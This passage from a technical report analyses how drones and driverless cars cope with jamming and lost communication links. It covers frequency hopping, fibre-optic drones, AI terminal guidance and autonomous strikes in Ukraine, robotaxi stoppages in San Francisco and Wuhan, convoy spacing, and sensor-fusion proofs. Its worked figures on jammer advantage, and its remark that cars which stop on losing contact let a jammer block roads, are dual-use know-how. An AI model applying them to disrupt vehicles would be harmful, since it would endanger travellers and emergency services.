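Here P_j and P_s are the powers of the jammer and the wanted transmitter, and d_j and d_s are their distances from the receiver. Suppose all the transmitters have the same power, the operator is 5 kilometres from the drone, and the jammer is 500 metres beyond it. At the drone, the jamming signal is 100 times as strong as the command signal. At the operator's receiver, 5.5 kilometres from the jammer, the jamming signal is slightly weaker than the video signal. The operator might therefore still receive video, though of poor quality, from a drone that no longer responds to commands.

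### Keeping the link alive

With *frequency hopping*, the transmitter and receiver change channel many times a second in an order that only they know. If a jammer covers 8 of 80 channels, it blocks about 10 per cent of messages, and a command sent three times on random channels is lost about once in a thousand times. A jammer that covers all 80 has to divide its power among them. In the example above, that would reduce its advantage at the drone from 100 to 1.25, which could still be enough to disrupt the link.

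Sharifi and colleagues consider hopping well suited to small drones because it needs little extra hardware, but they warn that some jammers can detect and follow the hops. Studies of these defences are hard to compare because they use very different jammers and measures of success.

The operator can use a *directional antenna* to concentrate power towards the drone. If this makes the commands 10 times as strong, they reach about three times as far in open air. Antenna arrays are usually too large to fit on the drone itself, whether for the control link or for satellite navigation.

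A *relay* is another radio, often on a second drone, that passes the signal on. Halving the distance a signal travels makes it four times as strong when it arrives. The relay's height may matter more than its distance, because a drone that descends behind a hill can lose its link even without a jammer, while a relay high above can still reach it. However, the relay's own links can also fail.

*Fibre-optic cable* replaces the radio link. The drone unwinds a thin cable behind it that carries commands to the drone and video back to the pilot. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that cable-guided drones now make up 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The figure covers only the National Guard, but it shows that keeping a pilot in control under jamming is practical on a large scale.

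The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. It also does not protect satellite navigation from jamming, although a pilot with clear video may not need satellite navigation. *Russia’s faith in ‘error-free’ killer robots and global divisions* (2026) adds that discarded cable has already caused lasting environmental harm.

### Deciding that the link is lost

Typically, the ground station sends the drone a short message at regular intervals, and the drone's software declares the link lost after missing several in a row. Requiring more missed messages reduces false alarms but delays the drone's response. Suppose the station sends one message a second and ordinary interference blocks 20 per cent of them at random. If the software waited for 5 missed messages in a row, it would raise a false alarm in about a quarter of 20-minute flights. Waiting for 10 would cut that to about 1 flight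 in 10,000, but a drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel 150 metres before it responded.

Partial jamming can be worse than a complete loss. If a jammer blocks 80 per cent of the messages, the operator can barely steer, but each message that gets through restarts the count. The 10-message rule would take about 42 seconds on average to declare a lost link. A rule based on the share of messages lost over the last few seconds would respond sooner.

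The software may also wait briefly after declaring the loss, in case the link returns. A drone that has just flown behind a building may recover contact within seconds, but one flying towards a jammer is more likely to worsen the interference by continuing, because the jammer's signal gets stronger as the drone approaches.

### Hover, return, land or continue

Sharifi and colleagues list hovering, returning home and forced landing as common responses, depending on the autopilot's settings. A drone with a stored route can also continue it.

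| Response | What it depends on | Where it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | A steady position and enough battery | Inside the jammer's range, where the link may never return |
| Return home | A correct position, a clear path and enough battery | Near tall obstacles, in a strong headwind, or without reliable satellite navigation |
| Land | Clear ground below | Over people, roads or water |
| Continue | A correct position and a route that is still safe | Where other aircraft or new restrictions have made the route unsafe |

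Hovering gives the operator time, but uses battery power that the drone may need to get home. Wind can make the return flight much longer than the outward one. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second through the air, with a wind of 8 metres per second behind it, covers 6 kilometres in a little over 4 minutes. Flying back against the same wind takes more than 14 minutes. A rule that sends the drone home when half the battery is left would not leave it enough power for this return.

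Continuing the flight may be the safest choice for a delivery drone on an approved route if the route soon leaves the jammed area. Returning can create a hazard when one jammer affects a whole fleet, because many drones may turn back at once and cross paths at the same preset height. The traffic-management link that normally keeps them apart may also be down.

### When the way home is jammed too

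Most small drones rely on satellite navigation alone to return home, so an attacker who jams both the control link and the satellite signal leaves the drone unable to receive commands or navigate back.

Spoofing can be worse than jamming here, because the drone may complete its return and land in the wrong place. An operator with a working link might notice the error on the video and take over, but when the link is jammed, the drone has to detect the error on its own.

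Lost-link software should therefore check whether the drone's position estimate is reliable before choosing a response. If it is not, inertial sensors can take over briefly, and a camera may be able to guide the drone for longer. If neither works, the drone can still stay level and control its height, but it will drift with the wind. In a wind of 5 metres per second, a drone descending from 100 metres at 2 metres per second could land as much as 250 metres from where it started. Landing immediately is then the least bad option over open country, but it is a poor one beside a motorway.

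### From the pilot's screen to the onboard camera

Fixed responses such as returning home are of little use to an army whose drones meet the strongest jamming close to their targets. Much of the recent work in Ukraine concerns *first-person-view* (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot flies through live video. In last-mile targeting, the pilot chooses a target while the video still works, and software on the drone keeps following it if jamming cuts the link. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) compares this to a camera's autofocus and calls it fairly standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet. The final stretch to the target is usually a few hundred metres, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*.

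The method spread quickly, reaching large-scale use on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on medium-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art. Many of the National Guard's drones now use cable, so the newsletter's claim that the technology largely solved the problem of jammed links is too broad, but pilots do report a benefit. One pilot, describing a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank, told Reuters, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it" (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025).

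Three tasks that news reports often describe with the single word "autonomous" carry different risks:

- **Following** means keeping track of one object that a person has already chosen. The software can still drift onto something else nearby.
- **Recognising** means assigning an object to a type, such as a vehicle. The software can assign the wrong type.
- **Selecting** means deciding which object to attack. No person has looked at that object at all.

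Most drones in Ukraine are only partly autonomous. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, wrote in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets independently. In June 2026, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported that pilots still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the final part of the flight.

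One developer told Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that both sides already had fuller autonomy but did not use it widely. Some drones can also switch between piloted and autonomous operation. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes one, used by a Ukrainian brigade, that works in either mode, including under jamming.

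### How reliable is the guidance?

The best-known figure comes from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, head of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, who told the Kyiv Independent that software made by his company had raised one brigade's hit rate from 20 to 80 per cent. If that held generally, a unit would need an average of 1.25 drones per hit instead of 5. But these are preliminary results from one brigade, and they depend on how strong the jamming was and which targets the pilots chose before and after the brigade began using the software. A hit rate also doesn't show whether the target was what the pilot or the software took it for.

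Azhnyuk also says that the newer software can keep tracking a vehicle passing through shadow or a soldier under trees. Older software followed a patch of pixels, which changes when a shadow falls across it, while a network that recognises the object can find it again. This is plausible, but a pilot from Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that "it's still raw, unfinished tech" and that it handled moving targets badly, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. He may have used a different or older product, but his account is still valuable because he wasn't selling anything.

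There is much less evidence on decoys, smoke and unfamiliar objects. There seem to be no published independent tests of how often these drones follow or attack the wrong thing under such conditions. LB.ua asked about decoys in its interview, but the answer came from The Fourth Law's communications director.

Thick smoke or darkness can hide an object from an ordinary camera, whether a person or a neural network interprets the image. A good decoy might fool both. But a pilot may notice that the scene makes no sense, or turn away, whereas a network trained on certain types of object may classify an unfamiliar object as one of them.

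Accuracy also depends on the share of vehicles in view that are military. Suppose a network recognises 90 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. On a stretch of front where half of 1,000 vehicles are military, it correctly flags 450 and wrongly flags 10. On a road where only 20 of the 1,000 are military, it correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags about 20, so more than half of its identifications are wrong. Software that does well in trials at the front could therefore be dangerous near a town, where most vehicles are civilian.

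### Two cases without an operator

The best-documented failure of a drone without a link happened in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation. The drone flew in a group of about six, which transmitted no radio signals and carried cameras and small computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian experts who examined data from one of the computers found terrain images for navigation and code for recognising certain types of target.

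Before launch, an operator chose a petrol station as the target for a Russian drone, whose software was apparently trained to pick out propane tanks once it arrived. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby without reaching the tanks.

The case is weak evidence that the network misidentified something, because the known failure was in navigation and people had sent the drone to a petrol station. However, nobody could call the drone off once it was in the air.

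Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in the case. Reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones from the attacks, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said these were the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian autonomous drone.

There is much less evidence for an earlier Ukrainian case. A drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that ten drones with no link and no video attacked whatever they recognised in an area near Bakhmut in 2024. Piloted drones later showed that they had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calls these statements the only evidence that such a system has killed soldiers, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in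 Ukraine* (2026) also treats the event as unconfirmed. An inspection afterwards can show what the drones hit, but not what they nearly hit or why.

### Does jamming justify more autonomy?

The military case for autonomy is that jamming can't cut off a drone that has no control link. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser on electronic warfare, says that jamming over Kyiv stops Russia's long-range Shahed drones when they rely on satellite navigation or radio, but not when they fly autonomously (UNITED24 Media, *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*). Each side's jamming thus gives the other a reason to remove the link. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that such incentives will completely remove humans from targeting decisions.

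That argument is much stronger for software that follows a target a person has chosen than for software that selects its own. If a drone flies the last 300 metres at 20 metres per second without a link, it arrives 15 seconds after its pilot chose the target. The pilot can't call it back, but an artillery crew can't recall a shell either. A civilian might still walk into view during those 15 seconds, or the software might switch to the wrong vehicle, but a person looked at a particular object and chose it. When software selects the target after a long flight without a link, nobody has seen what is there. An army would want such a drone because of jamming, but jamming doesn't make the drone's identifications more accurate.

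An army facing jamming has other options. It could control a drone by cable, which keeps the pilot in control but shortens the range, or have the drone abandon an attack if it loses its link before a person has chosen a target, which means more missions fail. An army that thinks it is fighting for survival may refuse to accept these drawbacks. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing such a threat will use any means it has.

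Hoskins also criticizes the usual remedy of having a "human in the loop" approve each target. He calls it "a nonsensical argument" because operators come under pressure to accept whatever the AI suggests. If he is right, a working link protects civilians less than it appears to. But losing the link still removes the only person who could stop an obvious mistake, even if that person usually defers to the software.

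Ukraine's position is unclear. Its Ministry of Defence prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages, according to UNITED24 Media, a state-backed outlet. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons. According to Meduza, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Even last-mile targeting complies with the ministry's rule only if a person's check of the target before the link failed still counts as verification.

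Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that existing law governs human decisions and does not cover attacks like these. Countries met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, and the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to Russian and US opposition. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, so armies may well establish their own practice before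 any treaty is agreed.

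## What driverless cars do when the network fails

A driverless car that loses its mobile connection can still steer, brake and detect obstacles, because the software for those tasks runs on the car. It loses outside help, such as a person's advice, instructions from the company and messages from other cars. Most companies say their cars would then pull over. Yet robotaxis have repeatedly stopped in traffic in large numbers, although a network failure has not been confirmed as the main cause of any incident described here.

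### What runs on the car and what needs a network

| Function | What the network carries | What the car can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | The car's question and a person's advice | Drive, but resolve unusual situations alone |
| Remote driving | Live video one way, driving commands the other | Drive itself; if it is stuck, someone has to come to it |
| Map updates | Road closures and changed layouts | Use its stored map, which may be out of date |
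| Fleet dispatch | New trips, orders to park or return to the depot | Finish its current trip |
| Vehicle-to-vehicle messages | Positions, speeds, braking, sometimes detected objects | Rely on its own sensors |

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that staff can advise Aurora's driverless trucks but cannot steer or brake them. Waymo's letter describes a similar system, in which staff answer the car's question within seconds, but the car usually resolves it before the answer arrives.

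Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to its letter, staff can take over only when the car is stopped or moving at no more than 2 miles per hour, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a more limited tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February, Waymo had used it only in training.

Delay matters much more for remote driving than for advice, because a car that receives advice can check it against its own sensors before acting. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, lists average one-way delays from 100 to about 300 milliseconds, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels 4.2 metres at 50 kilometres per hour, but only 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour.

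But that check can fail. The senator's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. So even a working connection carries some risk. The companies also describe encryption and login checks, which help against forged advice but not against jamming.

### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car that cannot safely continue its trip should reach a *minimal risk condition*, which is a stable, stopped state. In their letters, Waymo and Zoox say their cars can pull over without a connection, and Nuro says its cars automatically come to a "safe state". Motional's cars would move to a safe position or stay in one, then make a controlled stop. Aurora says its trucks would, for example, pull off the freeway if nobody answered a request. The letters do not say how long a car may drive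 without a connection before stopping, or what it does when there is nowhere to pull over.

Markey's office argues that stopping after a lost connection shows how much the cars depend on people. That may be true in unusual situations, but Motional says it stops its cars "out of an abundance of caution", so they may still be able to drive without a connection.

A stop that is safe for the passengers can still endanger other people. Suppose a two-lane road can carry 1,800 vehicles an hour in each lane, and 2,400 an hour are using it. If a robotaxi blocks one lane, the queue grows by 10 vehicles a minute. After half an hour, 300 vehicles are waiting, and at 7 metres each they fill both lanes for about a kilometre. The queue may trap an ambulance or the crew coming to move the robotaxi.

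Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as level 3 automation. Level 3 requires a person ready to take over, whereas a level 4 car handles its own failures. His proposal would make it harder for a company to call a car fully driverless if the car relies on remote staff to get it out of traffic.

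### Cruise in August 2023

About ten cars belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, blocked two narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach on a Friday night. Others stalled near a music festival several miles away. Cruise at first blamed the festival for "wireless bandwidth constraints", according to Fortune (2023). The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach* reported that a Cruise manager told a city official the festival had affected mobile connections and remote advisers' ability to route cars.

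Cruise soon changed its account of the North Beach jam. According to KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023), the company said a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with the lead car, which stopped to wait for advice. More pedestrians then delayed it, and other Cruise cars queued behind it. The jam lasted about 15 minutes.

After the correction, Cruise still said that limited bandwidth had delayed advice to several cars, and that near the festival this delay and the crowds meant field staff had to move some cars by hand. It also said that its cars would try to pull over if the network failed. A slow connection may be harder to handle than a lost one, because the car may keep waiting for an answer. The pedestrian interfered deliberately but did not attack the network.

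### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. The delays added to already severe congestion.

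The cars had few problems early in the power cut. The Voice of San Francisco reports that requests increased in the evening as the cars met more dark intersections. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis were stuck for at least two minutes. That would be about half of Waymo's national fleet, so the figure may count stops rather than separate cars.

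Waymo's letter says it has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. (KQED reports that Waymo employs 70 in total.) If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, 70 people could have handled them in about 50 minutes, so the average workload doesn't explain the backlog. The requests probably came in bursts, took longer to answer, or needed staff with particular training.

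Even a small excess of requests can cause long delays. If a team can answer 140 requests a minute and 160 arrive, 600 are waiting after half an hour, and a new request takes more than 4 minutes to reach a person. Smith notes that a poorly managed queue can make these delays much worse. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff who answered requests in order of arrival might have spent time on cars that could not move anyway.

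Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suggested that the power cut might also have disabled wireless communications. Waymo does not report this, and it was able to direct its fleet to pull over and park, so many of the cars must have had a working connection. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

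The backlog also affected emergency services. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one waited 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told regulators that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and emergency workers had moved two.

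Waymo has since changed its software so that the cars cross dark intersections more decisively, and says it can now add staff more easily in a major incident. The software change is probably more important, because it reduces requests just when they would otherwise surge.

### Wuhan in March 2026

The Wuhan stoppage looks most like a network failure, but the cause remains unconfirmed. On the evening of March 31, 2026, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped on roads across the city. A traffic police officer said at least 100 were affected, according to Reuters (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reported that some stopped in the middle lane of a ring road. Police blamed a suspected "system failure" and said nobody was injured.

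That phrase could mean a fault in the cars, in Baidu's servers or in the connection between them. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that a recorded message in one car gave a "network issue" as the cause, and quotes Tongji University professor Zhu Xichan, who thought a communication breakdown was more likely. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested either a cloud communication problem or a software flaw.

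*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), on iFeng Tech, states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud and stopped where they were, but gives no source. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) reported that Apollo Go had still not published the cause.

None of these accounts reports an attack, and local jamming fits the facts poorly. The cars were scattered across a large city, and passengers could phone the police and customer service, so at least some of the mobile network was working. A fault in a server that all the cars used would explain the pattern better.

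After the cars stopped, human support also seems to have struggled. One passenger reached an operator through the emergency button within seconds, according to FintecDaily. Another said the system repeatedly ended his emergency calls and that he phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered (iFeng Tech's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026). Some passengers spent nearly two hours on an elevated road.

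China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months after the incident, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. Apollo Go returned to three outer districts of Wuhan in August.

### Stoppages without a reported network failure

Robotaxis can also block streets when their connections work. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes dozens of Waymo cars stuck in San Francisco traffic after a fireworks display. Several of the cars ran out of battery. In November, Waymo paused its service in the city after cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

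| Incident | Trigger | Network failure | Overloaded human support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, August 2023 | Pedestrians in North Beach; festival crowds elsewhere | Slow connections, according to Cruise | Slow advice, but no reported staff shortage |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Power cut that turned off traffic lights | None reported | Yes, the main cause according to Waymo |
| Apollo Go, March 2026 | Unexplained "system failure" | Plausible but unconfirmed | Probably, after the cars stopped |
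| Waymo, July 2026 | Ordinary gridlock, then empty batteries | None reported | None reported |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Flooded streets | None reported | None reported |

Robotaxis in the same fleet share software, servers and support staff, so one unusual event can stop many of them at once, whereas a confused human driver usually blocks one street. Adding support centres protects against a fire or power cut at one of them, but not against a surge in requests from the whole fleet.

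### Convoys that lose their messages

Vehicles in a convoy can drive close together because each one receives speed and braking data directly from those ahead. Jamming this data forces the vehicles to rely on radar and cameras, which can detect braking only once the vehicle in front has begun to slow.

Two vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) with a gap of 0.6 seconds, or 18 metres. The front one brakes at 8 metres per second squared, but the one behind can brake at only 7. If a message lets the second vehicle start braking after 0.3 seconds, it stops about a metre behind the front one. If it has to rely on radar and starts braking after 0.5 seconds, it hits the front vehicle at a relative speed of about 25 kilometres per hour.

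A safer gap without messages might be 1.4 seconds, or 42 metres. The second vehicle has to drop back another 24 metres, which takes 12 seconds if it drives 2 metres per second slower than the one in front. But it becomes safer well before then, because driving slower also shortens its stopping distance. At 28 metres per second, it could stop about 4 metres short of the vehicle in front even if the gap were still 18 metres. The first second or so after the messages stop is therefore the most dangerous, and the vehicle should slow down immediately.

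Longer convoys take longer to spread out. With five vehicles behind the leader, the last has to drop back 120 metres. That takes a minute if none of them drives more than 2 metres per second slower than the leader. It can take 12 seconds if each drives 2 metres per second slower than the one ahead, but the last vehicle then slows to 20 metres per second, which could be dangerous on a motorway.

Without messages, a small change in speed can grow down the line because each vehicle reacts late and then overcorrects. If every vehicle slows by 10 per cent more than the one in front, a drop of 2 metres per second at the front becomes a drop of about 5 metres per second by the tenth vehicle behind. Larger gaps and gentler control reduce this effect.

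A roadside jammer that covers a kilometre of road would affect a vehicle at this speed for about 33 seconds, but a jammer in a nearby car could follow the convoy. Its signal might reach only the vehicles at the rear, which then couldn't tell the others about the problem. Each vehicle therefore has to notice missing messages for itself. If an attacker jams the radar too, the larger gap may not be enough, and the vehicle has to rely on its cameras or lidar.

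### Shared perception with late or missing data

With *shared perception*, a car receives information about objects that other vehicles or roadside sensors have detected, such as a cyclist behind a parked lorry. If the data arrives late, moving objects appear in the wrong place. When a message is 0.3 seconds old, a car travelling at 15 metres per second appears 4.5 metres behind its true position.

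The receiving car can correct most of the position error caused by a delay if the message includes the time of measurement and the object's speed. If the object is a car that starts braking at 6 metres per second squared just after the measurement, the corrected position is wrong by only 0.27 metres after 0.3 seconds, but by 3 metres after a full second. The receiving car should therefore give older messages less weight and eventually discard them.

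The type of data cars share also affects how well the system copes with partial jamming. Cars can share raw measurements, numerical features or lists of objects, much like the early, middle and late fusion described earlier. If a jammer destroys 10 per cent of packets at random, an object list that fits in one packet arrives 90 per cent of the time, but a feature map that needs 50 packets arrives complete only about once in 200 attempts. Resending lost packets helps but delays the data.

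When no message arrives, the car should treat the hidden area as unknown instead of empty. A car approaching a blind corner at 50 kilometres per hour needs 19 metres to stop, as in the earlier example of a hidden car. If shared data had shown the road was clear, but the car's own sensors cover only the next 12 metres, it has to slow to about 37 kilometres per hour when the data stops. Shared perception is much safer if losing it only makes the trip slower, but a car that has already entered the corner too fast cannot recover the lost distance.

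### Continue, slow down, pull over or stop

| Response | When it works | Main danger | If a whole fleet does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue alone | The car's sensors work and the road is familiar | It meets a situation it cannot resolve | Traffic keeps moving, but the company cannot redirect the cars |
| Slow down | The car has lost convoy messages or shared perception | Faster traffic behind | Roads carry fewer vehicles |
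| Pull over | There is a safe space within reach | The space is occupied, or the car blocks access | Spaces may run out |
| Stop in lane | Steering, braking or sensing has failed | Collisions and blocked emergency vehicles | Roads across the city may close |

Losing the mobile connection does not make a car's sensors worse, so it is rarely a good reason to stop in a lane. Stopping at once can also prolong the outage. If a jammer covers a kilometre of road, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour leaves the jammed area within 72 seconds, but a car that stops inside it stays out of contact until the jamming ends or someone moves the car.

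Continuing to drive is less useful if the company's servers have failed, because reaching another area won't restore the connection. The car may not be able to tell a server failure from a local loss of signal. A sensible rule might let it continue for a few minutes, avoiding difficult junctions, and then pull over while it still has a choice of places to stop. Varying the time limit randomly between cars would help keep a whole fleet from looking for spaces at once.

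When these measures fail, retrieving the cars takes time. If 20 crews each need half an hour per car, moving 100 cars takes two and a half hours, even without traffic. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), city officials and Waymo agree that companies rely too much on emergency workers to move the cars.

The fallback also affects what an attacker can achieve. If cars stop in their lanes whenever they lose contact, someone who can jam a mobile connection can block a road without deceiving any sensor. If the cars continue and then pull over, jamming still causes delays and leaves passengers without remote help, but is much less likely to trap an ambulance.

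## What can be proved about false measurements and lost links

A test shows how a defence coped with the attacks that researchers tried, while a theorem can cover every attack within stated limits, including untried ones. The theorem guarantees nothing outside those limits. A car with radar, cameras and lidar can come close to meeting the conditions for outvoting one false distance, but a drone that relies on satellite navigation alone can't meet them for its position. The theorems on lost links assume a limit on how much the attacker jams, which a defender usually can't enforce.

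### Outvoting a false sensor

Suppose n sensors measure the same distance and up to f of them may give false readings. If n = 2f, f sensors can all report the same false value while the other f report the correct one. The software would receive the same readings if the two groups swapped roles, so no rule can pick the correct group every time. With one more correct sensor, the correct value has a majority. The software therefore needs at least 2f + 1 sensors, which means three for one false reading and five for two.

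The sensors must be comparable, meaning that they measure the same property of the same object. They must also be independent, so that one attack can't corrupt several of them. A car's six radars may count as only one sensor if a single transmitter can reach them all.

Working sensors rarely agree exactly, so simple voting on their values doesn't work. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990), each sensor instead reports an interval that must contain the true value if the sensor is working. If at most f of n sensors give false readings, the true value lies in at least n − f of the intervals. The software reports the range from the smallest to the largest value that lies in at least n − f of the intervals.

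Suppose radar places a car 18 to 20 metres away, the camera 45 to 55 metres away, and lidar 49.5 to 50.5 metres away.

| Sensors used | False sensors allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, camera and lidar | 1 | 49.5–50.5 m |
| Radar and camera | 0 | No overlap, so at least one is false |
| Radar and camera | 1 | 18–55 m |

With all three sensors, only the values from 49.5 to 50.5 metres lie in two intervals, so the result is lidar's interval. The radar measurement must be false because its interval lies entirely outside that range. With radar and camera alone, the software can detect the conflict but can't tell which sensor is wrong. It can conclude only that the car is between 18 and 55 metres away.

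*Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) used a proof-checking program to verify that the result always contains the true value if no more than f sensors are false. This holds even for the 18-to-55-metre result, which is so wide that it is nearly useless. Marzullo proves that the result is no wider than at least one of the original intervals if fewer than half the sensors are false, but it can be wider than all of them if half or more are false.

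### What a false sensor can still do

An attacker who can't exclude the true value can still widen the range that the method reports. If the false radar interval is 46 to 48 metres, it overlaps the camera's interval but not lidar's. The values in at least two intervals run from 46 to 48 and from 49.5 to 50.5, so the method reports 46 to 50.5 metres. The software can no longer tell whether radar or lidar is wrong, because the camera's interval overlaps both. But the attacker can't move the lower end below 45 metres, where the camera's interval begins, so the precision of the other sensors sets a known limit on the harm.

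The fused interval can also jump. As the false radar interval slides up towards the camera's, the fused interval stays at 49.5 to 50.5 metres until the radar and camera intervals touch at 45, then stretches to 45 to 50.5. Rushby warns that such a jump could pass through the controls and jolt the vehicle. He describes an alternative by Schmid and Schossmaier that takes the (f + 1)th largest lower end and the (f + 1)th smallest upper end. In the example, it gives a less precise 45 to 50.5 metres from the start, but small changes in the readings can cause only small changes in the result.

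Three sensors may not give a precise result if one is false and can report an interval of any width. Suppose two honest sensors report 40 to 50 and 49 to 59 metres, and a false one reports 0 to 200. The combined result is 40 to 59 metres, nearly twice as wide as either honest interval. Marzullo shows that, in this case, the total number of sensors must be more than three times the number of false ones to keep the result as precise as an honest sensor's, so one false sensor requires at least four in total. A car's software could avoid this loss of precision by rejecting intervals wider than a sensor's specification allows.

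*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) presents a method that doesn't require knowing each sensor's error in advance. It averages the readings of every group of N − q sensors, where q is the number that may be false, and picks the group whose readings lie closest to their average. With readings of 19, 51 and 50 metres, it would choose the camera and lidar and report 50.5 metres. It requires the same minimum number of sensors, N ≥ 2q + 1, which ensures that every group contains at least one that is not false.

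### Whether a car's sensors qualify

The proofs assume that the intervals describe the same object. On a real road, the software must first determine whether the radar and the camera have detected the same car. If there are two cars, at 19 and 50 metres, and the software treats their distances as conflicting measurements of one car, it could discard the measurement of the nearer car.

The guarantee also requires every interval from a sensor that is not under attack to contain the true distance, but learned perception can usually provide only a probability that it will. Suppose each sensor's interval is right in 99 per cent of frames, independently. Without an attacker, two of three sensors would be wrong at once in about 1 frame in 3,400, or once every three minutes at 20 frames a second. If an attacker already controls the radar, a single error by the camera or lidar would make two sensors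 wrong. This would happen in about 2 per cent of frames, or once every 2.5 seconds. Most of these errors would probably be small, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

Bad weather can remove the benefit of having a majority of correct sensors, even when it makes no sensor's reading false. In thick fog, a correct camera might only be able to place the car somewhere between 0 and 200 metres. That interval is consistent with both the false radar reading and the correct lidar reading, so the combined result stretches from 18 to 50.5 metres, in effect as if there were only two sensors.

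Attackers may also reach several sensors at once, as Zhu and colleagues did when they hid a car from camera, lidar and radar. No vote among those three sensors can then help. Marzullo's limit, f, applies to the total number of different sensors that fail during the time it takes to read them all, so an attacker who targets one sensor at a time can still exceed it by switching targets during that period.

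### Using the vehicle's motion

A moving vehicle gives the software more to work with, because successive readings must fit a possible path. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out exactly when such readings are enough to recover the vehicle's true state. Their model is

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

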